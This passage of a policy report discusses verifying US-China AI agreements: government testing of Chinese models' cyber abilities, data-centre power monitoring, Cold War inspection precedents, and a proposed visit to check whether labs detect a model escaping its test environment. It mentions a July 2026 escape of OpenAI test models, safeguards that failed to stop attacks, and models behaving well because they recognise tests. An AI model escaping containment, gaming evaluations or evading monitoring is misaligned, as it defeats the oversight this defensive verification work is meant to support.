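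CAISI combined the results on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a problem. The leading American model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. V4's odds are therefore about 13 times lower, so it would solve about 7% of the problems that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

In July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published the results a few days before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One asked the model to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never took full control of its target, while the strongest American models did so in about 20 cases. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that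 K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the American models. The other test was a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

These results should have calmed Washington a little. DeepSeek's own figures implied that China was two months behind, so in this case outside testing made a rival look less threatening than its own claims did. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was not reassured. In November it found that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", and a low score on an ordinary evaluation will do little to comfort anyone who believes that.

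Beijing appears to have made no public reply to the tests, but it did answer the wider American accusation that Chinese companies copy American models. According to Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026), a foreign ministry spokeswoman asked the United States to "stop making groundless accusations to smear China". Chinese commentary is also suspicious of testing. When CNAS proposed that the US government publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, a Chinese journal translated the report. According to its introduction, carried by the business site Huxiu (2026), such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the US government to suppress China.

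American conduct gives that reading some support. Daniel Remler, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months. If officials choose when to publish tests, a Chinese reader will suspect them of timing publication to suit themselves. CAISI's choice of what to test also matters. It has measured how often Chinese models censor their answers, and found that one Moonshot model was highly censored in Chinese but much less so in English. That is useful to a foreign customer, but it has little to do with the risk of war.

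The American government can test China's best public models and publish the results, but China cannot easily do the same with American models. America's strongest models are closed, and their developers bar customers in China. A Chinese tester who got around that bar would still face safeguards that American and British testers could switch off when they measured American models. Washington has broken no rule by testing Chinese models, because Chinese companies chose to publish the weights for anyone to use.

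### What an agreed version would add

Satellites and downloads already reveal a lot, but the first benefit of an agreement would be more accurate numbers. Suppose China declares that a site uses 200 megawatts for AI, and an outside estimate agrees but could be off by a factor of 1.4. The true figure could then be anywhere from about 143 to 280 megawatts. The 80 megawatts above the declared figure would be enough for some 38,000 H100s, or nearly half of Horinger's present capacity, judging by the ratio of power to chips there. An electricity meter on the cables into the site might be off by 2%, which would reduce the possible undeclared capacity to about 1,900 H100s.

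A simple scheme could have these parts:

- Each side gives the other a yearly list of data centres that use more than an agreed amount of power for AI, with location, owner and expected growth.
- Both promise not to interfere with satellites or to disguise cooling equipment. The two superpowers made similar promises about missiles in 1972.
- A meter of an agreed design records the power entering each listed site, and both sides receive the same weekly average.
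- A few times a year, either side may ask for a closer look from the air at a listed site.

The closer look could borrow from the Open Skies taxi option, in which the host supplies the aircraft. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check whether a site is operating, but neither China nor the United States will let a foreign drone near its data centres. Instead, the host could supply a drone with a thermal camera certified by both sides and fly it along an agreed route while the visitor's operator watches the screen. Both sides would keep a copy of the recording. With three days' notice, the host could switch off chips to make the site look smaller, but the meter would show the drop. Keeping the chips off for months would be more convincing, but the host couldn't use them for training during that time.

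Lists and meters carry a risk that Open Skies flights did not. A photograph of a base is out of date once the troops move, but a list of data centres stays useful for choosing targets. Most US data centre addresses are already public, but many Chinese ones are not, so China would be giving away more, as the Soviet Union would have in 1955. Negotiators could start with sites that Epoch AI or its competitors have already described, since confirming them would reveal little.

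Russia's reason for leaving suggests a further rule, that the results should go only to the two governments and the exchange should stop on the day either gives notice of leaving. A country that stayed in would then know that it was not passing information to a former partner through a third country.

The same approach would make the model tests less offensive. Each government could publish the subjects and scoring of its tests in advance and keep the questions secret, as CAISI already does with some of its own. It would test every public model above an agreed size within, say, a month of release, send the results to the developer's government a week before publishing, and include any reply in the same document. The tests would cover dangerous abilities such as hacking and leave out market share and censorship. For China to test closed American models, the United States would have to arrange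 access, which American companies would resist. The two governments could start by testing only models that anyone can download, including American ones, and comparing their scores. If Chinese and American testers got different results from the same model, they could find out why without accusing anyone.

### What a camera cannot show

Even if all of this worked, and both governments knew the power use of every large data centre to within a few per cent, they still would not know what the chips were doing. The cooling fans turn at the same speed whether a building is training a model to find flaws in military software or running one that helps schoolchildren with their homework.

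Hourly readings of a data centre's power use would hint at whether it is training a model or serving users. A long training run draws fairly steady power for weeks, while the power used by a public service tends to follow its users' waking hours. The hint is unreliable because a company can serve customers by day and train by night on the same machines, or run pointless calculations to smooth the curve. Hourly readings would also expose a laboratory's schedule, so a host would probably share little more than a weekly average, which would not show whether the machines were training or serving users.

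Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building does not reveal its users. AI companies rent computers from larger firms such as Amazon and Oracle and often keep the terms secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concluded that the US government could not know how China was using its computing power without some form of customer records. A military laboratory might rent a tenth of a commercial site, or a site in another country.

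Outsiders who learn what a data centre is for usually learn it from people. In September 2026 TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. The chips would be used to answer users' questions and, for now, not to train models. That detail would matter a lot to a government worried about a sudden lead. It came from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and satellite images of the finished building would not reveal it because they would show only the cooling towers.

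Computing power is also a poor guide to ability. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of one of China's largest sites, yet CAISI put the best Chinese model it had tested by May only about eight months behind the frontier. Better training methods make up for some of the missing chips. Tests of public models measure ability directly, but a government that kept its best model secret in a declared building with an accurate meter would still pass every check described here.

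## Visiting each other's laboratories

The staff of an AI laboratory know what its chips are doing, and visiting foreign experts can ask them. Governments usually arrange such visits in pairs, with each side hosting the other's experts in turn. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists attended nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which reassured both governments enough to ratify a treaty. A few years later American, British and Russian experts toured one another's biological laboratories. Those tours mostly confirmed the suspicions that had prompted them, and the governments let the visits lapse.

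### Two explosions, measured by both sides

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons, but by 1988 neither superpower had ratified it because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. Soviet officials and many American specialists thought seismometers were good enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Open Nuclear Test Facility to U.S. Scientists*. The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which uses a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and a bigger explosion crushes it faster. Instruments on the surface measure this speed by sending electrical pulses down the cable.

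The two governments settled the argument by trying the methods side by side. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes a plan for one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, with both teams measuring each on site. Scientists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories had never worked together before. The US Air Force flew 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment to the Soviet site, as photographs in the center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show. The Soviets invited the Americans to bring their own drilling rig and bore the hole to their own standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

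The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet test on 14 September. On the day of the Soviet test, the White House announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and "nonintrusive", and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). Nobody could have analysed much data by then, so the statement is better evidence of what Washington wanted than of what the scientists found. According to the James Martin Center's *Lab-to-Lab*, the scientists' comparison helped negotiators write the verification rules for the treaty, which entered into force in 1990.

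Those rules addressed the fear of spying. A visiting team had to bring two identical sets of its measuring equipment, and the host chose one for the visitors to use and kept the other to take apart. The host could also fit devices to the visitors' cables to block signals that might reveal the bomb's design.

### Ten minutes beside a warhead

In 1989 the United States maintained that nobody could verify a limit on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences wanted to show that radiation detectors could at least find a warhead on a ship. On 5 July their scientists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* off Yalta, where the navy had left a single nuclear missile in its launch tube. Cochran, who led the five American physicists, recalls in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011) that he bought $70,000 worth of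 detectors for the trip. The physicists could place a detector on the tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead, but could not open anything.

He learned only the evening before that his team would have ten minutes to record. A KGB officer stood over the Americans to enforce the limit, but they added "setup and calibration" periods and collected about 24 minutes of data. They stretched the rules even though they had no hostile purpose and good reason to please their hosts.

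The detector showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, so it had found the warhead. Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, concluded that the measurements revealed no sensitive design information. They learned that the weapon's uranium was almost all highly enriched, that little heavy metal shielded it, and that the Soviets had recycled uranium from their reactors. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory later compared the published readings with a library of American warhead designs and worked out the warhead's general type. Cochran thinks this did the Soviet Union no harm, but he records that the Russian weapons laboratories disputed his claim that such readings are harmless. He also records that Chinese scientists may have repeated the analysis. A host should therefore judge how sensitive readings are by what someone with a better library of designs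 could learn from them years later.

The visit was not reciprocal. The US Navy opposed any arrangement that would let Soviet officials inspect its ships, and the American government opposed the experiment itself. Gorbachev had ordered that the warhead be made available despite strenuous objections from Yuli Khariton, a leading weapons designer, which made the offer more convincing. The Soviets also flew helicopters carrying neutron detectors past the cruiser and detected the warhead from about 70 metres. Some months later, Soviet scientists told Cochran that they used the same helicopters to count warheads on American ships.

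Cochran suggested to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that both navies store their short-range nuclear weapons ashore. Powell turned the idea down in December 1989, partly because there was no effective way to verify it. President Bush ordered the weapons off surface ships in September 1991, and Gorbachev followed within days. The failed coup in Moscow that August probably had more to do with these decisions than the experiment did.

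### The weapons laboratories in the 1990s

In February 1992 the directors of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore, and the directors of the American laboratories then went to Russia's secret cities. The scientists began with an unclassified subject that interested both sides, the use of explosives to produce very strong magnetic fields. They ran a joint experiment in 1993 at Sarov, the Russian counterpart of Los Alamos. From 1994 the work turned mainly to protecting Russian plutonium and uranium from theft, and American teams paid for fences, locks and radiation detectors at the gates.

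Both governments feared that bomb material would be stolen, so Russia had a practical reason to let Americans in. Even so, congressional auditors found in 2001 that Russia was keeping the US Energy Department out of about 100 of the roughly 250 buildings whose security it wanted to improve. At some sites, Russian staff photographed and filmed the new equipment to show that they had installed it. Russia ended most of the cooperation in late 2014, after seizing Crimea.

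A similar exchange with China ended much sooner. American and Chinese weapons scientists started working together in 1994, and in 1998, at an institute near Beijing, they demonstrated equipment for guarding nuclear material. In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which Beijing denied, and the exchange stopped. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, with 59 counts of mishandling secrets. He spent nine months in jail before prosecutors dropped all but one count, and the judge apologised to him. A laboratory that hosts Chinese visitors today has to consider how its own staff of Chinese origin would be treated if something leaked afterwards.

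### The biological sites

Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989 and exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. He had worked for Biopreparat, its nominally civilian arm. Under British and American pressure, Gorbachev agreed to let a joint team see four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) gives the fullest account. It is by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in every round of visits.

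Diplomats spent months negotiating the length of each visit, the conditions of access and the boundaries of each site. The hosts used the time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, they cited quarantine to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and away from aerosol test chambers. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said some milling machines were for grinding salt.

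Frank Malinoski, an American army researcher on the team, described the trip in Frontline's *Frank Malinoski*. The visitors had two days at each site. They met perhaps 10 to 30 people at institutes that employed thousands, and walked through large rooms with no equipment left in them. Official answers were vague, but in the corridors some Soviet scientists boasted that the Americans had no idea how virulent plague could be. The team concluded that the programme was offensive, mostly from its size and what Pasechnik had told them. Kelly says the visits confirmed Western intelligence but never produced a "smoking gun".

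The Soviets then asked to see American sites, and in December 1991 they toured three military sites and a vaccine contractor. They found derelict production lines and bunkers from the programme that the United States had ended in 1969. One of the visitors, Kanatjan Alibekov, the first deputy head of Biopreparat, had believed until then that the Americans still had a secret programme. He says in the Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that the abandoned buildings convinced him they did not. But a general in charge of military biology had told his subordinates that they would lose their jobs if they found no evidence of an American weapons programme, and the Soviet side officially claimed that the United States had a mothballed capability. Alibekov resigned and moved to the United States in 1992.

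In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed on visits to any non-military biological site at about a day's notice, and on working groups to arrange other exchanges. British and American officials saw four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, according to the UK Parliament record. At three of them they found evidence of suspicious activity since 1975, including aerosol chambers and large production lines in hardened buildings. But two of the plants shared their grounds with other organisations of concern. The Russians defined a site by its legal boundary, so the team could visit these neighbours only by giving up a visit somewhere else.

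The Russians made their return visits in February and March 1994. They chose an American animal disease laboratory, the British vaccine firm Evans Medical and two plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer. One of the Pfizer plants had been built to make anthrax in the Second World War and had long been derelict. Pfizer worried so much about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it let the Russians in. Evans Medical, which had government advisers beside it throughout, handled its visit comfortably. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to harm Pfizer commercially, but other American drug companies were alarmed. Lisa Seachrist of BioWorld later reported that the industry opposed visits under a proposed treaty protocol on the grounds that a knowledgeable inspector might pick up valuable secrets and the visit itself would bring bad press. Kelly counts the industry's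 anger among the reasons the United States rejected the protocol in 2001.

Each side wrote its reports for its own capital and showed nothing to its hosts. The process stopped mainly because Russia would neither open its military laboratories nor give a full account of the old programme. In May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to visits to these laboratories, but *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg 1996) found a year later that none had taken place. By then officials in Washington had other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed. The Russian foreign minister wrote to the US secretary of state in April 1996 but got no reply.

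### Why the results differed

| | Nuclear tests, 1988 | Warhead at sea, 1989 | Biological sites, 1991–94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large was the explosion? | Can a detector find a warhead? | Is there a secret weapons programme? |
| Equal terms | One explosion each | None; only the Soviets hosted | Return visits, but far fewer suspicious sites in the West |
| Instruments | Agreed beforehand | Visitors' detector, ten minutes | Sampling and documents in dispute |
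| Results | Both teams measured both tests | Teams compared and published data | Secret reports to each capital |

Reciprocity seems to have mattered least. The warhead measurements went well without any return visit, while the Russian demand for reciprocity led to counter-accusations. Malinoski thought the demand was a stalling tactic. Kelly agrees that it weakened Western confidence, but adds that it kept the process going and probably helped Soviet laboratory directors accept foreigners.

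A narrow question and shared results accompanied every success, but it may have mattered more that the hosts in the nuclear cases had nothing to fear from an honest answer. Russia did have something to hide, and a truthful tour of Obolensk could not have been reassuring whatever instruments were used. The biological visits gave Britain and America good grounds for worry, so they were useful even though they failed to build trust. They also failed to build trust on the Soviet side, because the Soviet visitors saw the truth about the American programme but their superiors had already decided what they should report.

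### Managed access

Managed access means inspection rules that let a host hide unrelated secrets while answering the visitor's question. The most developed rules of this kind are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. A member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection at any site. The accused member cannot refuse, but the convention's executive council can block a frivolous request by a three-quarters vote. The inspection can last up to 84 hours.

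The host negotiates with the inspectors over what they will see. It may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether certain listed chemicals are present. It may ask the inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them, or in exceptional cases let only one inspector into a room. But if it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way. For example, if inspectors suspect that a covered vessel in a factory contains nerve agent, but the vessel's shape is a trade secret, the owner can keep it covered and offer a swab from its drain. The inspectors can set their instruments to show only chemicals on the convention's lists, so the swab won't reveal what else the factory makes.

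American chemical companies practised with trial inspections, and in 2004 they passed on the lessons to drug companies in a project at CSIS, a Washington think tank. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so most of the experience comes from routine visits to declared factories, which are much less tense. Kelly writes that limited access failed in Russia because it needs close cooperation. Visitors whose hosts have already lied to them see each covered object as another lie.

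### The accusation of September 2026

American and Chinese AI companies would host visitors in a hostile climate. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber security agency issued a joint warning about "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

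According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), the companies allegedly got around access limits by sending requests through several routes and sharing bulk-bought subscriptions among their developers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the agencies said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training a model left out the cost of the data it had taken this way.

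China denied the accusation the next day. Its foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The ministry is right that developers everywhere distil models, usually their own. But that defence does not deny that the six firms used answers from American models, or address the charge that they broke the American companies' terms of use.

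After this, an American company would see any Chinese visitor as someone who might copy its work. A Chinese company would expect American visitors to be looking for proof of distillation to use in a sanctions case. Both fears are reasonable, so visits would need rules that assume bad faith on both sides.

### What a visitor could look at

The AI incident reports and declarations discussed earlier depend on laboratories doing what their governments say they do. A visitor could check this in six ways.

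| What visitors examine | What they could learn | How a host could mislead them | Danger to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test procedure | Whether staff follow the declared steps | Stage a careful test for the occasion | Low |
| Safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests | Whether they work on agreed examples | Strengthen them for the week | Moderate: visitors find the gaps |
| Security arrangements | Who can reach the model weights | Show only the best-guarded site | High: a plan of the defences |
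| Logs of past tests and alarms | What happened when nobody was visiting | Edit them | High, unless the host blacks out details |
| Staff interviews | Whether people understand the rules they describe | Coach them, or hide the critics | Moderate: recruiters meet the staff |
| A test run on the host's machines | How a model behaves on the visitors' own questions | Substitute a tamer model | Moderate: visitors collect answers |

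A test run lets visitors learn the most while the host reveals the least. Suppose a host claims that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. The visitors bring 300 questions the host has not seen, and the two sides agree to accept the claim if the model answers no more than six. A model that refuses 99% of such requests will pass about 97% of the time, while one that refuses only 95% will pass less than 1% of the time. Because the questions might themselves help a weapon-maker, the visitors would use ones that touch on dangerous subjects without containing recipes.

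The host could still run the test on a different model from the one it uses. To reduce this doubt, it can give the other government a hash of the model's weights months before the visit. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. During the visit, a machine computes the hash again. A match shows that the model being tested is the one the host named, but not that the host has no others.

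The host could also send the other side a hash of each week's log throughout the year. A computer can recompute all 52 hashes in minutes, but people can read only a few of the logs, so the visitors would pick three weeks by lot. To deceive them, the host would have had to falsify the logs as it wrote them, before knowing which weeks the visitors would read.

### Weights, methods and people

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a memory stick. Copying it out over an office connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours, so a three-day visit is long enough to steal it. If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit a second, copying takes about 93 days. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025. Laboratories should have them whether or not they host visitors, and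 visitors' equipment should never connect to their networks.

Training methods are harder to protect because visitors can remember what they hear. One remark about how a team fixed a failed training run might save a competitor months. Hosts can let visitors meet only the staff who test and secure the models, not those who train them, much as factories cover equipment during inspections. Excluding visitors who work for a developer, or recently did, also helps, though they are often the ones who best understand what they see.

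Answers to test questions are less of a worry. Long answers to all 300 questions would total about 400,000 tokens, and one billion tokens is 2,500 times as much. Visitors who took home only the number of refusals would have no answers to train on.

Visitors to any good laboratory may try to recruit its staff. Malinoski noticed that, as far as he knew, no Soviet official had tried to recruit anyone on the Western team, and concluded that Moscow did not really believe there was an American programme. A spy agency that did believe in one would surely have tried. At an AI company, a visitor could learn in an afternoon which engineer everyone else asks for advice. A host can protect its staff by giving visitors job titles instead of names and sending an escort to every interview. But Soviet staff spoke more freely away from the official meetings, so visitors will learn less from escorted interviews.

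### Proving a fact without showing the model

Scientists who inspect warheads have worked for decades on how to verify an object without learning its secrets. One approach is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the sensitive measurement and shows only a green or red light, but both sides have to trust the device. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. An inspector passes neutrons through a warhead that he trusts to be real and through one that the host presents, and compares the results. The host loads the detectors in advance with the opposite of the expected pattern. Where 300 neutrons should arrive, it preloads 700 counts, and where 600 should arrive, 400. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends at about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about its design. The inspector chooses at random which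 set of detectors to use on which object, so a host that cheats will probably get caught.

Computer scientists have proposed similar proofs for AI. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the weights, that a model with a given hash got a given score on a given test. In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues described a system that does this for published benchmarks. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, which has so far limited the method mostly to small models.

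A cheaper alternative is to run the model in a secure enclave, a part of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip produces a signed statement identifying the program it ran. The visitors can load secret questions, the host can load secret weights, and both receive only the result. But the host keeps the machine in its own building, and in 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat several makers' enclaves with cheap equipment and even forge the signed statements. Two rivals would therefore have to guard the machine together, or buy one at random from a shop on the day of the visit.

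Either method proves a result for only one file on one test. It does not show whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test, or whether the host has a stronger model elsewhere.

### Visits so far

Most joint tests, such as those run by the American and British safety institutes and their international network, have been between friendly countries. In the summer of 2025, the rival companies Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published the results. No American or Chinese government team is publicly known to have tested a model inside a laboratory in the other country.

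The allied tests show that outsiders can do useful work within a company's limits, and both sides have learned practical details from them, such as how many days testers need. The tests prove little about visits between rivals. Britain already shares intelligence with the United States, so an American company that admits British testers hardly risks arming an enemy, and nobody expects the testers to look for evidence to support sanctions. The nuclear laboratories are the better precedent, although their scientists, unlike AI companies, were not trying to sell competing products.

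### A three-day visit

Suppose the United States and China agree to exchange visits on one question: if a model under test tries to leave its test environment, does the laboratory notice and stop it as quickly as its government has declared? The escape of OpenAI's test models in July 2026 showed why a foreign government might care, and the visitors can answer the question without seeing any weights. A Chinese team would visit an American developer, and an American team would visit a Chinese one within a month under the same rules. (The details here are invented.)

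Each six-person team has two testing specialists, a security engineer, a diplomat and two interpreters. The host gets their names 30 days ahead and may refuse two of them without giving a reason. The American government would have to find a company willing to host a visit, because it cannot easily force one to. Officials could rehearse the visit with the company and stay with its staff throughout, as British officials did at Evans Medical. They would also have to check whether the visit requires a licence, because American export rules can treat showing technology to a foreigner as an export.

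The visitors bring two identical copies of a small program that imitates an escaping AI agent but is not itself an AI model. The program tries to reach a forbidden internet address, copy itself to another machine or use a stolen password. The host takes one copy apart and runs the other in an isolated replica of its test environment, with no real model inside.

| Day | Visitors' access | What stays closed |
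|---|---|---|
| 1 | Briefing on the declared procedure; control room for the tests; interviews with four people whose jobs the visitors pick from a list | Training staff, and any screen that shows unreleased models |
| 2 | The drill: 60 escape attempts at random moments over ten hours | Which kinds of attempt got through |
| 3 | Alarm logs for three past weeks chosen by lot; writing the report | Model names, code and the addresses of other systems |

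If the host catches all 60 attempts, the visitors can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 5% of attempts like these. The program chooses the type of each attempt and reports only the total to the visitors, because a list of what got through would help a thief. The host sees every result and can repair the gaps. The staff know the drill is coming, which weakens the test. Logs from past weeks partly make up for this, because they show how long alarms went unanswered when no visitors were watching. A host that catches every attempt might still fail to contain an agent much cleverer than the program.

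The visitors leave phones, watches, laptops, cameras, memory sticks and their own notebooks outside. The host supplies numbered paper, and both sides get copies of every page at the end of each day. Either side may photocopy a document only if the other agrees, and nobody exchanges private contact details.

Before the visitors leave, the two teams sign one report in both languages. It records the question, what the visitors saw, what the host withheld and why, the result of the drill, and any point on which the teams disagree. Each team will also brief its own government privately, and no rule can prevent that. But the joint report makes it hard for either government to announce a finding that its own experts did not sign.

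Some conduct would suggest that a visit has turned into intelligence gathering:

- Visitors ask about training data, chip numbers or model size, none of which affects whether an alarm works.
- The visiting side replaces a testing specialist at the last minute with an expert on training or chip design.
- Someone leaves the agreed route more than once, or looks for a moment alone with a particular engineer.
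- Staff receive job offers or friendly messages from strangers soon afterwards.
- Details that only the visitors saw turn up in a cyberattack, a competitor's product or a sanctions file.

Curious engineers ask stray questions, so the host should treat the first one as an accident. The head of the escorts can raise it with the visiting team's leader the same day and note it in the joint report. After a second warning, the host can end that person's visit without sending the rest of the team home. The last two signs may appear only months later and could have other causes, but they would justify refusing the next visit until the other side explains them.

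Visitors should watch for the tricks used in 1991: newly emptied rooms, sudden safety rules, and the same few people answering every question. A general at home may also have already decided what they must find. A good host can still convince the visitors, as the Americans convinced Alibekov, so their government should send at least one person senior enough to contradict the general.

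## Choosing the parties, the legal form and the order of steps

Two governments that want to exchange declarations or visits have to decide who else takes part, what kind of text they sign, which officials run the arrangement and what they do first. The United States and China faced all these choices in 2026 and settled several almost by accident, because they discussed AI in the same meetings as tariffs.

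### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Before 2026, the US and Chinese governments had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the delegations as mismatched. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion moved to politics and trade.

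MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. By 6 May the White House and Beijing were considering official talks, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, and Beijing had not yet named his counterpart. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing the Wall Street Journal, listed three risks on the proposed agenda: frontier models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and large attacks by non-state groups using open models.

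The presidents met in Beijing in mid-May. Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. He also said that there would be no such talks if China were ahead, and that he planned to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then take them to the world (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Chinese commentators said instead that Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

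Relations worsened over the summer. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and that Alibaba banned Anthropic's Claude internally after a Chinese database reported a backdoor in it. Xiao, the deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, also criticises Beijing for publishing no clear agenda of its own, which left Washington to shape the talks. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing*, found on 19 September that the May meeting had produced no signed text and that American chips licensed for China were still not being shipped.

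Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York the next day for their eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under that trade mechanism and would follow up through it (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

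President Trump sounded much less interested in rules. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting President Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Xi, standing beside him a few hours later, said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, sees a gap between Trump's public posture and his private diplomacy. The two are easier to reconcile if he objects to rules made by many governments, since he can leave a bilateral arrangement whenever he likes.

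The governments announced the dialogue, and the incident channel that came with it, on 25 and 26 September. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence", according to EconoTimes, but the Chinese text did not use it. An American official might later argue that the dialogue covers only the most advanced systems, while China's account of the summit referred to preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which could include fraud with faked videos. The negotiators could avoid that dispute by listing the systems the dialogue covers in an annex.

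Bessent gave the fullest account of the American agenda in a speech on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to share their methods of testing advanced models ahead of release, to make sure that people stay in charge of the technology, and to have the direct channel for incidents. China's published summary of the dialogue had mentioned neither testing nor human authority over decisions. Exchanging testing practices would reveal little, but it would reassure the other side only if the talks also covered whether developers follow the methods they describe.

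On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the same day Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Bessent returned with an unwritten understanding about human involvement in military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

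By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the AI exchange promised for that month, and neither appears to have reported holding it since. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### Two governments or many

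Several larger groups of states have discussed military AI since 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States wrote a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and invited other states to endorse it. The UN General Assembly took up the subject in 2024.

| Forum | Result | Who joined | Who stayed out |
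|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | A short call to action | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Ten measures, such as legal reviews, testing and the ability to switch a system off | 58 states by late 2024, mostly American allies and partners | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | A "blueprint for action" | 61 states, including the United States | China |
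| General Assembly resolution, December 2024 | A request for states' views and a UN report | 159 votes in favour, including the United States and China | Russia and North Korea voted against |
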